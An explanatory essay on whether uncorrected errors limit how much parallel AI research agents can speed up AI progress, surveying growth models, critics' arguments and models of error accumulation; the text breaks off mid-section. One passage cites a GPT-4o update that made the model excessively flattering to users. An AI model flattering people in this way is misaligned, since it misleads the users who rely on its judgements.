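# Do uncorrected errors limit how much parallel AI researchers can speed up research?

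## The question and the ideas needed to judge it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. The systems propose changes to training methods, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. A laboratory with a model that can do a human researcher's work can run as many copies of it at once as its chips allow. Many forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on these parallel copies. How far to trust the forecasts depends on how much more many copies achieve than a few. One reason to doubt them is that some results will be wrong, and other copies will build on those results before the errors are corrected.

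The number of AI researchers working in parallel could be very large, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second, and that this figure would reach many millions within a few years. Capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to a data note of November 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

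### The feedback loop

"Software" in this debate means everything about an AI system except the hardware: architecture, training algorithm, data, prompting, and the surrounding code that turns a model into an agent. If better software halves the computing power needed to run each copy of an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. The extra copies do more research, which improves the software again.

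Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and a modest difference in that rate can decide the outcome. In a toy model from Forethought, one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months there are two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Those doublings take three months and four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes half as many again as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the number of researchers becomes infinite at month eight. Real systems would hit physical limits before then.

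A laboratory can also use an efficiency gain to increase serial speed, running each copy faster instead of running more copies. A researcher who thinks four times as fast finishes the same chain of thought in a quarter of the time, whereas four researchers at ordinary speed have to find four useful tasks.

### Research speed in one equation

Economists who study the loop mostly start from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

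dA/dt = δ · N^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, N is the number of researchers working in parallel, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. Research speed is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. Because β is above zero, each further improvement of the same percentage takes more work than the last.

The parallel exponent λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, four times the researchers give four times the speed. At λ = 0.5, they give twice the speed, and a thousand times as many give about 32 times. Nobody has measured λ well. Tom Davidson, co-author of the Forethought analysis, gave a median estimate of about 0.4 in a forum comment and added that there is "really not much evidence pinning this down".

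The returns parameter r is the number of times AI capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With r = 2, doubling all the research ever done on the software makes it four times as good; with r = 0.5, the same doubling improves it by about 41%. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles if it is below 1. Forethought's fizzling example works out to an r of about 0.63, and its accelerating example to about 1.7.

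Much of the argument about errors depends on how these two parameters are connected. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that once AI supplies all the research labour, N becomes the laboratory's computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so A enters the equation a second time. The exponent on A rises from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if that exponent exceeds 1, which is equivalent to λ being larger than β. In this simple case r equals λ/β, so anything that lowers λ lowers r in the same proportion, whereas a change in δ does not affect r.

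Published estimates of r fall both above and below the threshold of 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates r at 1.07 for the efficiency of AI software, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and lists earlier central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Progress accelerates in 49% of his simulation draws, but he does not interpret that share as a probability. Forethought's range was roughly 0.5 to 2 after adjusting for hardware being held fixed. The forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* objects that all such estimates rest on very imperfect data about research inputs and outputs.

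Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to the threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. Because the central estimates are this close to the threshold, even a small loss from errors could matter if it changes r.

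### Effective scale and four things that reduce it

Effective scale is the number of ideal researchers, who make no errors and never duplicate one another's work, that would make the same progress as a given group of agents. If one agent alone is worth one ideal researcher and λ is 0.5, ten thousand agents have an effective scale of one hundred. A single agent can also be worth less than one ideal researcher. Forethought says the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one, in which case ten million of them would do the cognitive work of a few thousand people.

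The measure treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer-science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. An effective scale is therefore meaningful only for work that the agents can do at all.

**Duplicated work.** Agents that cannot see one another's notes may repeat the same work, for example by each discovering that the same change to the learning rate helps. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with four isolated agents sharing the same total budget. The four agents did better on three tasks, by 10% to 21% on average. On the fourth task, improving a script that trains a small language model for five minutes, they only matched the single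 agent. Accumulated errors are unlikely to explain the missing gain, because a program scored every candidate in these tasks, so a bad idea used up one trial and went no further. Duplication is a more likely explanation, but the experiment does not isolate it, and the paper attributes the plateau that all its set-ups reached to agents becoming anchored to their own past attempts.

**Coordination overhead.** Agents can reduce duplication by sharing what they find, but they then spend effort dividing the work, reading each other's results and combining them. They can also become too alike. Tan and colleagues tested a team of communicating agents that periodically started afresh. Before its first fresh start, the team led isolated agents by 13% on one optimisation problem and trailed them slightly on another. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes a system of research agents under a leader agent, which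 was used to tune GPU kernels, the small programs that do a chip's arithmetic. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced kernels with 1.9% to 27.5% lower latency than agents exploring independently. They also beat agents that shared without roles, by 1.3% to 33.9%. A person or an agent has to assign those roles and keep them suitable as the work progresses.

Some steps in AI research must happen in sequence. The main training run of a frontier model can occupy a large data centre for several months, and no number of agents can study the finished model before it exists. Suppose a new generation takes four months of research followed by two months of training. Unlimited researchers could at best remove the four months, a threefold speedup. Ord calls the time for one full cycle of research and training the generation time, and proves that progress cannot become infinite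 in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Forethought replies that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A thirtyfold gain, for example, might cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold efficiency gain for the new system. In its view, training time would delay an intelligence explosion more than prevent it. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can come arbitrarily close to zero.

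**Uncorrected errors.** The equation assumes that every researcher's effort raises A, with no separate term for wrong results. In a well-documented case from machine-learning research, some effort did not raise A. In 2025 several groups reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, raised the scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, even when the rewards were random or incorrect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, traced the effect to the presence of the test problems in Qwen2.5's training data. Shown the first 60% of a problem, one Qwen2.5 model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model from Meta. On a newer set of problems the Qwen model's rate fell to zero, and on freshly generated arithmetic only correct rewards gave steady gains.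 The usual chat format had also lowered the model's score before reinforcement learning, so part of the later improvement only made up for that loss.

A leak of this kind can raise scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), mixing the problems from six benchmarks into a small training set raised a model's average score on those benchmarks from 42.5% to 53.3%. On two of the six, the contaminated model beat one trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

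Suppose those research groups were AI agents, and one reported that a rough reward that is easy to produce works as well as an accurate one. Others adopt it, tune the rest of their training recipe around it and measure new ideas against an inflated baseline. Each may do its own part without error. A duplicated experiment wastes one agent's time, whereas the loss from a false result grows with the number of agents that rely on it. Checking can prevent that loss, but it takes labour and compute that could have gone into new work, so it also counts towards the limit that errors place on the speedup. Wu and colleagues published within months of the papers they corrected. Agents that work much faster than people would produce far more follow-up work in those months, though they could also check sooner. The argument about errors is largely about whether agents would build on false results faster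 than they correct them.

### Three strengths of the claim about errors

People who say that errors will hold back parallel AI research may mean quite different things.

In the mildest case, errors lower output by a constant factor. If half of all results are worthless at every scale, δ halves and r stays the same. Forethought's accelerating example would then reach its asymptote in sixteen months instead of eight. A laboratory can make up for this loss with more chips.

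In a stronger version of the claim, the share of effort wasted by errors grows with the number of agents, so returns diminish faster. This lowers λ, and r falls with it. Starting from Tadepalli's value of 1.07 for r, a drop of about 7% in λ would bring r down to 1, and a drop of 20% would bring it to 0.86. With r below 1, the loop would slow down instead of accelerating.

The strongest version of the claim is that effective scale stops rising beyond some number of copies, because the extra agents' errors and the work of checking for them cancel out everything those agents add. Research would continue at the capped scale, but because ideas keep getting harder to find, its proportional growth would slow unless the agents themselves improved.

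The table gives effective scale under each version, taking λ = 0.5 as the case without errors. The other values are illustrative.

| Parallel copies | No errors | Half of output lost | λ falls to 0.4 | Ceiling at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 251 | 60 |

With four agents, the ceiling has no visible effect. At ten thousand, the three versions give 50, 40 and 60, which are too close to distinguish with a single noisy measurement. They separate clearly only at a million. One comparison between a large team and a small one is therefore weak evidence, and we need to measure how the gap changes as the team grows.

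Two complications affect all three versions. Better models may make fewer mistakes or catch more of them, which would raise any limit that applies at today's level of capability. Errors may also do more damage in some kinds of research than in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. They also show how the slower part can limit overall progress. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency, however many agents worked on it and however few mistakes they made.

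## The skeptics' argument and the replies

Most skeptics of parallel AI research give reasons other than errors. They argue that agents will duplicate one another's work, that coordinating them will take too much effort, that some steps take time however many agents are available, or that no copy can solve the hardest problems. Skeptics bring up errors mostly when they doubt that a laboratory could tell good results from bad ones.

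### Speed and ability

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that more agents make research faster but add little ability to solve harder problems. Naam, a futurist and novelist, compared experiments on groups of agents with the assumptions in models that predict an intelligence explosion. In the experiments, gains on harder problems often shrank very quickly as the groups grew, and may even have stopped. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless agents find much better ways to divide up such problems.

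Naam plots the two sets of curves for up to 100 agents and then extends them to a billion. He scales each curve so that going from one to ten agents gives a gain of one unit. At a billion agents, the gains in the explosion models are orders of magnitude larger than those he extrapolates from experiments. Over that range, the gain depends heavily on the curve's shape. If every tenfold increase in agents adds one unit, a billion agents give a gain of nine units. If gains follow a power law with λ = 0.5, they give about 14,600. At 100 agents the same two curves give 2 and 4.2 units, so an experiment of that size could distinguish them, but it could not show whether either curve continues to a billion.

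Naam's curves also differ from Jones's equation in that they plot ability on harder problems, while the equation gives the speed of research. If a hundred agents finish in one month what a single agent would finish in ten, research runs ten times as fast, even if the group solves only problems that the single agent could eventually have solved. His evidence therefore counts against an explosion mainly if continued progress needs ideas that no current copy would reach, however fast it worked. Naam treats whether groups of agents can produce such breakthroughs as an open and harder question.

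A curve of this kind could flatten because the agents fail to catch errors or because none of them can solve the problem. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem. A hundred independent attempts then have a 63% chance of including a correct answer, but the group benefits only if it can pick that answer out from about 99 wrong ones. Without a reliable test, it may do little better than one agent. If every agent's chance is zero, more attempts don't help, even if the group catches every error. Naam suggests that the limit may lie in the structure of machine-learning problems.

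Mathematics provides an apparent counterexample. Noah Smith, who published Naam's post on his blog, notes in his introduction that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Smith also questions how much the limits of swarms matter while the underlying models keep improving so steadily.

Toby Ord, quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reached a less pessimistic result by asking how much work a single agent would need to do to match a swarm. A swarm of four agents used about twice as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) as a single agent with the same performance, so each member used about half as many as the single agent. Because the members ran simultaneously, the swarm could in theory finish in half the time,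 which corresponds to λ = 0.5. Ord estimates a three- to fivefold gain from ten times as many agents, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7.

Ord had hoped to find a lower value, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. Clark observes that swarms seem to lose efficiency with size in much the same way as human teams. Most estimates of r come from the record of human researchers, so they would have been too high if agents worked together much less well than people do. Ord's figure includes what the agents lost to their own mistakes during the task, but leaves out mistakes that damage later projects.

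Naam had argued in an earlier post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step, even when AI does all the research. He tentatively estimated that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. Neither estimate isolates the effect of errors. Naam finds the experimental evidence on swarms thinner than he would like and expects to revise his conclusion. He has made predictions about data Anthropic recently released, which he treats as a natural experiment, and has listed measures of agent scaling to track.

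### How many agents a project can absorb

A laboratory might have more agents than it can use, even if they are all excellent. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that economists' models have left this limit out. In Jones's equation, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress, even when λ is well below 1. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the factory could use more engineers.

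Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. The term covers anything that helps people or agents divide research, do it in parallel, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's work on teams of agents is an example. In his model, effective research input is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that parallelization technology can put to use. A laboratory whose tools can use only 1,000 agents gains nothing by running a million. This limits effective scale at any moment, but better technology can raise the limit.

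Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory has 1,000 agents, can use all of them, and gets ten times as many in each round of self-improvement.

- If the number it can use also rises tenfold each round, the ceiling never matters and the conventional forecast stands.
- If that number rises only fivefold, the laboratory can use 125,000 of its million agents after three rounds. Trammell's model still produces an explosion here, though a slower one, as long as the ceiling rises faster than the technological frontier advances.
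- If the ceiling rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Trammell attributes the ceiling to sequential steps, duplication and coordination, and does not discuss the accumulation of wrong results. His model could still account for such errors. Agents cannot safely combine findings they cannot trust, so an easier way of checking results would also raise the number of agents a laboratory could use.

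Trammell himself makes some of the replies to this argument. New copies can start with the same weights and context as existing ones, and they can share code, experiment logs and other machine-readable results without years of education or onboarding. He expects this to bring a large one-time improvement in how many researchers can work together, after which a fast-growing population of agents could reach the ceiling again. On sequential steps, Forethought replied that laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. Trammell accepts that technology can shorten a chain of dependent computations, but points out that adding chips of the same speed cannot.

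He still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he disputes the usual evidence for this, especially for when it would happen, because almost nobody has studied how fast parallelization technology improves. His model gives no explosion on a fixed stock of inputs if r is below 1, and if r is above 1, the outcome also depends on the ceiling.

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving increasingly large populations of agents one well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period helps researchers distinguish the diminishing returns to adding agents from those that set in as the remaining improvements get harder to find. Researchers could then see at what population size extra agents mostly duplicate work or make coordination harder, and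 how much that size changes with better tools. They would learn much less about errors, since a training run soon exposes a change that does not help. To measure the effect of errors, they would need a task in which agents have to build on one another's reports without an automatic score.

### Work that is hard to speed up or to score

Some skeptics doubt that AI can speed up enough of the research process for the number of agents to matter. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If that part takes 5% of the time, the job can run at most 20 times as fast. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman applied the rule to a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By his count, the scenario fitted more than a century of human work into a few years. It did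 so by assuming that AI would make research 5 times as fast once it could do all of a laboratory's coding, 25 times as fast once it could do the job of the best human researcher, and 250 times as fast once it was vastly better than that researcher.

Newman objected that speedups of this size require AI to accelerate almost everything a laboratory does, including cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. The forecasters had partly answered this in advance by arguing that AI could more than double the rate of progress by choosing much better experiments, even if implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to shorten it. Newman replied that research consists of many activities, and that better choices in one cannot make up for every delay in the others.

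In the discussion under the post, Newman accepted that his argument from Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. The forecasters meant the AI researcher behind the 25-fold speedup to do everything that a laboratory's researchers and engineers do to improve AI research. Such a system would leave no human tasks to slow it down, although training runs would still take time. Newman's objection then becomes a doubt about how soon anyone could build it. One of the forecasters agreed that planners tend to underestimate how long complex projects will take, and that his group probably needed to correct for this bias.

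One commenter imagined a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times as fast as the originals, and expected pure mathematics to progress more than a thousand times faster. This is weaker support for parallel research than it may appear, because the faster thinking alone would account for a thousandfold gain.

The forecast that Newman criticised assumed steep diminishing returns. It defined a superhuman coder as a system that a company could run, using 5% of its computing power, in 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The forecast assumed that this increase, to about 900 times the coding labour, would speed up research only fivefold. A skeptic therefore has to show that errors or other losses would reduce the speedup by more than the forecast already assumed.

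Newman's objection about evaluation is the one closest to the problem of errors. He does not see how a laboratory that finds it difficult to judge a model's output on subjective tasks could rapidly improve the model at those tasks, however much of its work it had automated. The same difficulty is central to *State of play of AI progress* (Lambert, 2025). Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, contrasts AI research with the game of Go, where AlphaGo far surpassed human players. AlphaGo had to deal only with the game, while AI research is open-ended and much of it cannot be verified in any simple way.

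Agents are well suited to rapid trial and error against a narrow measure, such as a benchmark score or the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Lambert thinks such work brings useful but modest improvements. Larger advances have depended on people looking through data, forming intuitions and taking risks on expensive training runs. While developing Tülu 3, a set of open models, he and his colleagues found that a small dataset for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, and agents that optimised only an instruction-following score would have had no reason to look for it.

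Narrow scores can also hide a mistake. Lambert cites the 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering to users, and he doubts that AI supervisors could monitor qualities like flattery. A laboratory run by agents could make the same mistake and then build on the faulty model. Most of the limits Lambert describes, though, have little to do with errors. They include growing complexity, which makes each new layer of a system contribute less, and scarce computing power. He thinks laboratories are unlikely to give autonomous researchers billions of dollars' worth of computing when they could use it for improvements they already know how to make.

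A commenter under Lambert's post defended the forecast at length. The commenter agreed that automating only the implementation of experiments would bring a limited gain, and expected about a threefold speedup from superhuman coders instead of the scenario's fivefold. The larger speedups come later, from AI that beats people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data. At that stage the scenario had 200,000 copies running at 40 times human speed, equivalent to about eight million workers, but only a 25-fold speedup. This is a good answer to the claim that agents will be confined to narrow optimisation. It answers the problem of verification only if better researchers are also better at recognising wrong results in work that has no reliable score.

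### Mistakes that copies share

Few prominent skeptics name the accumulation of errors as their main concern. The network scientist Petter Holme raises a similar one in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a response to an essay in *Science*. Holme is answering the argument that AI agents will become collectively superintelligent, just as humans together can solve problems that no individual could. He replies that groups also have mechanisms of collective stupidity. For example, a group may settle on an early wrong answer because each member takes the others' agreement as evidence. Human science has this problem too and still makes progress, so Holme's argument needs some reason to think that AI agents would be worse affected.

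One possible reason is that copies of a model are so similar. Trammell considers this a severe limitation today. Even if every instance of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, he writes, their biases would be highly correlated, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He is concerned about a shortage of different ideas, but the similarity would also weaken checking. If a bias leads one copy to accept a faulty argument, it will probably lead the others to accept it too, so adding more copies as reviewers is unlikely to catch the error.

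Trammell expects the limitation to ease because developers can change neural networks far more easily than anyone can change a human brain. Investment in fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and continual learning should eventually make teams of AI agents more diverse than human teams. How much this would help agents catch each other's errors depends on the kind of diversity, since agents with different specialities or styles of reasoning could still share a mistaken belief from the same training data.

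Easy information sharing between copies has mixed effects. With a shared log of experiments, new agents need less training and all agents can drop a disproved idea at once. But a false entry also reaches every agent as soon as someone writes it. Human laboratories pass on mistakes more slowly, and people in different places sometimes discover a problem because they never adopted the standard method.

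Copies can also check one another's work, and because of the diminishing returns that skeptics emphasise, this would slow research less than it might seem. With λ at 0.5, moving half of all agents from research to checking would slow research by only 29%. This reply is strong when the checkers can find mistakes by reading and reasoning, but weaker when they share a blind spot or need another expensive experiment to find out whether a result is true.

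### Better researchers as well as more of them

AI research also speeds up when each copy gets better, which debates about the number of copies can miss. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give this a large role in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts. They start from an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

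The result surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026 below 4%. They also stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If extra labour were the only cause and λ were 0.5, the laboratory would need about 2.9 times as many researchers to achieve that speedup.

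All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. One method extrapolates research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and learning from them, and gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028, although the group warns that such reports may be too optimistic. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match the 1.7-fold speedup. The date moves later when they also require a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, because the model then implies slower growth.

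Better research taste is a valid reply to Naam and Lambert, since a laboratory with better judgement can progress faster without adding agents and can waste fewer experiments on bad ideas. The measured speedup also counts against Lambert's expectation in 2025 that AI would bring plenty of progress but no obvious acceleration. On errors, it suggests only that mistakes by AI agents have not cancelled out their contribution at Anthropic, where people still take part in the research. The extrapolations would overestimate the speed of progress if the share of wasted effort rose with the number of agents, or if people could no longer review enough of the work.

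The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind at about the same time. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. METR's assessment influenced him, as did AI's progress in verifiable domains and what that progress might imply for AI research. How far that inference holds depends on how much of AI research can be verified the way mathematics can, and Lambert's doubts start from the same question.

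Researchers at Google DeepMind, whom Clark quotes, expect AI scientists to be limited mainly by physical resources and empirical validation, more than by a shortage of plausible ideas. They propose a market in which AI scientists would put forward experiments and compete for scarce equipment. In AI research the scarce equipment is mostly computer chips, and laboratories need the same chips to run the agents, test their ideas and repeat experiments whose results look doubtful. A wrong idea therefore uses chip time even when somebody catches it, and a larger population of agents will propose more ideas than the laboratory can test.

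## Theory: how errors build up when results rest on other results

The simplest model of accumulating error is a chain. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and the conclusion is right only when every step is right, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability

(1 − e)^n

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a chain of 10 steps succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of 100 steps 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Cutting the error rate to a tenth only allows a chain about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

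*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the formula by assuming that steps fail independently and that a single failure ruins the answer. The second assumption rules out noticing and repairing a mistake. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated revision, in which a language model sometimes spoils a right answer and sometimes fixes a wrong one. The same arithmetic can describe a line of research. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of spoiling sound work and a 20% chance of repairing spoiled work. The chance that the work is sound then settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. Without repair, it would be about 8% after 50 steps.

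Voting can stop errors before later steps build on them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave a small OpenAI model the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that errs once in a thousand moves has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake. Their system asked separate agents for each move until one answer led every other by three votes. If each agent picks the right answer with probability p and there is only one wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^3). At p = 0.999, the vote fails about once in a billion moves. The system solved the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per move.

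The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 that a circuit can compute reliably with unreliable components if they fail rarely enough and the designer duplicates enough of them. *Is This Correct?* (Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2022) points out that his circuit has a central planner who can duplicate any computation, while scientific literature has none. A laboratory that runs its own agents is closer to von Neumann's case. However, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in advance, and each move had one right answer that a program could match exactly. But in research, two agents asked whether a new training method works may give different answers that are both partly right.

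The chain formula can also be too optimistic, because an agent that makes a mistake may stick to it. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33%, but the model completed 22.2%. Across all ten models, however, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, which is higher than the roughly 34% the formula predicts. Most of the difference probably comes from how well each model recovers from mistakes, which the formula leaves out.

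### A shared stock of results

Parallel researchers add code, experiment logs and reports to a shared pool and draw on it for new work, rather than working in a single chain. The following model illustrates, with invented numbers, when errors in such a pool stay under control.

Each new result has an error rate e, the chance that it is wrong even when everything it builds on is right. It uses k earlier results and fails if any of them is false. Let f be the false share, the fraction of accepted results that are wrong. A new result is then wrong with probability

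w = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − f)^k

Checkers examine each result before others build on it. They reject a wrong result with probability c, the catch rate, and never reject a right one. A fraction (1 − c)w of all new results is wrong but passes, and a fraction 1 − cw passes in total. The false share among newly accepted results is therefore

(1 − c)w / (1 − cw)

While errors are rare, this is close to (1 − c)(e + kf). Each false result spoils about k later ones, and checkers miss a fraction 1 − c of those, so it leaves about k(1 − c) false results in the next round. The false share can stay low only if k(1 − c) is below about 1, because above that errors multiply like an infection.

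The table starts from a stock with no false results and sets e at 5%. Each round builds on the results accepted in the previous one.

| Round | 3 inputs, 80% caught | 3 inputs, 60% caught | 4 inputs, 80% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% false | 2.1% false | 1.0% false |
| 5 | 2.6% | 18% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 99% | 6.6% |
| 15 | 2.9% | 100% | 9.5% |
| 28 | 2.9% | 100% | 97% |

With three inputs, a catch rate of 80% holds the false share near 3%, while a catch rate of 60% lets errors take over within ten rounds. In the fourth column, errors still take over even though k(1 − c) is only 0.8, because every rejection also shrinks the pool of accepted results and so raises the share that is false. The false share in that column is still below 10% after fifteen rounds, so a laboratory could audit its results for a long time and find nothing alarming. At an error rate of 5%, three inputs require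 a catch rate of about 75%, instead of the 67% that the simple rule gives.

It is harder to recover from accumulated errors than to prevent them. Even when each new result rests on only three earlier ones and checks catch 80% of errors, a body of results that starts out more than about 32% false gets worse, because too many new results rest on false ones.

These equations don't include the number of agents. In the stable case, 100 attempts produce about 87 true results, 10 wrong ones that checkers reject and 3 wrong ones that they accept, whether there are ten agents or a million. Errors then reduce output by only a constant factor, as in the mildest version of the claim, at least before counting the work of checking. To support a stronger claim, a skeptic has to explain why adding agents would lower the catch rate, increase the number of inputs or make agents share more errors.

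The most obvious reason the catch rate might fall is that checkers have too many results to examine. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that a research community can filter out bad work only while the total effort needed to check its results stays within its capacity. Suppose a laboratory can examine 1,000 results a week and catches 80% of the wrong ones. If its agents produce 1,070 and the extra 70 pass unexamined, the overall catch rate drops to just under 75%, and with three inputs per result, the stock of results eventually fills with errors. Longer reports cause a similar problem. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, kept the amount of checking fixed and added true claims to documents containing a fixed number of false or unsupported ones. The documents became more likely to pass, and passing became weaker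 evidence that a document was sound.

A larger population could increase the number of inputs because it leaves more findings to combine. Whether that is harmful depends on what checkers examine. In the model of Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, each new unit of knowledge builds on one earlier unit, and some newcomers trace their dependencies back a fixed number of steps. When they find an error, they mark everything on that path as false. In a simplified version with a single original error, the error always dies out if at least six in seven newcomers check and look back at least five steps. It can survive forever if at most a quarter of them check. Looking back only two steps does not guarantee that the error dies out unless every newcomer checks.

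*Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2023) extended this to results with several inputs and to occasional saboteurs. Errors still die out if checks are frequent and deep enough, even when a check sometimes misses an error. They can survive if newcomers check less often than they make mistakes. Extra inputs can help, and in the simplified version frequent two-step checks succeed when each result has three or more. This differs from the illustrative model because newcomers inspect the work they build on, so each new result is another chance to find an old error, whereas checkers in the illustrative model judge only the new result. Agents that routinely re-examined their inputs could therefore keep errors under control in a much more interconnected stock of results, and the work of each check would not grow with the size of the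 stock.

The error rate may also rise as a field runs out of easy discoveries, which Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) call a "contamination trap" in *NOVA*. Suppose checkers accept every valid proposal and only 1% of invalid ones. When a tenth of all proposals are new and valid and the rest are invalid, 8% of what the checkers accept is wrong. When only one in a thousand is new and valid, the figure is 91%, even with the same checkers. If developers then retrain the model on accepted results, it may also produce the same errors more often. A larger population of AI researchers would run out of easy discoveries sooner, so checking has to improve as research advances. The error rate would rise more slowly if better models proposed fewer bad ideas.

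### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A laboratory with spare copies could try to raise its catch rate by having many of them vote on each result. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine, and 98% with twenty-five.

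Copies of one model do not satisfy the independence condition. Statisticians measure the loss with an effective number of voters. If the errors of n checkers have an average correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, together they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

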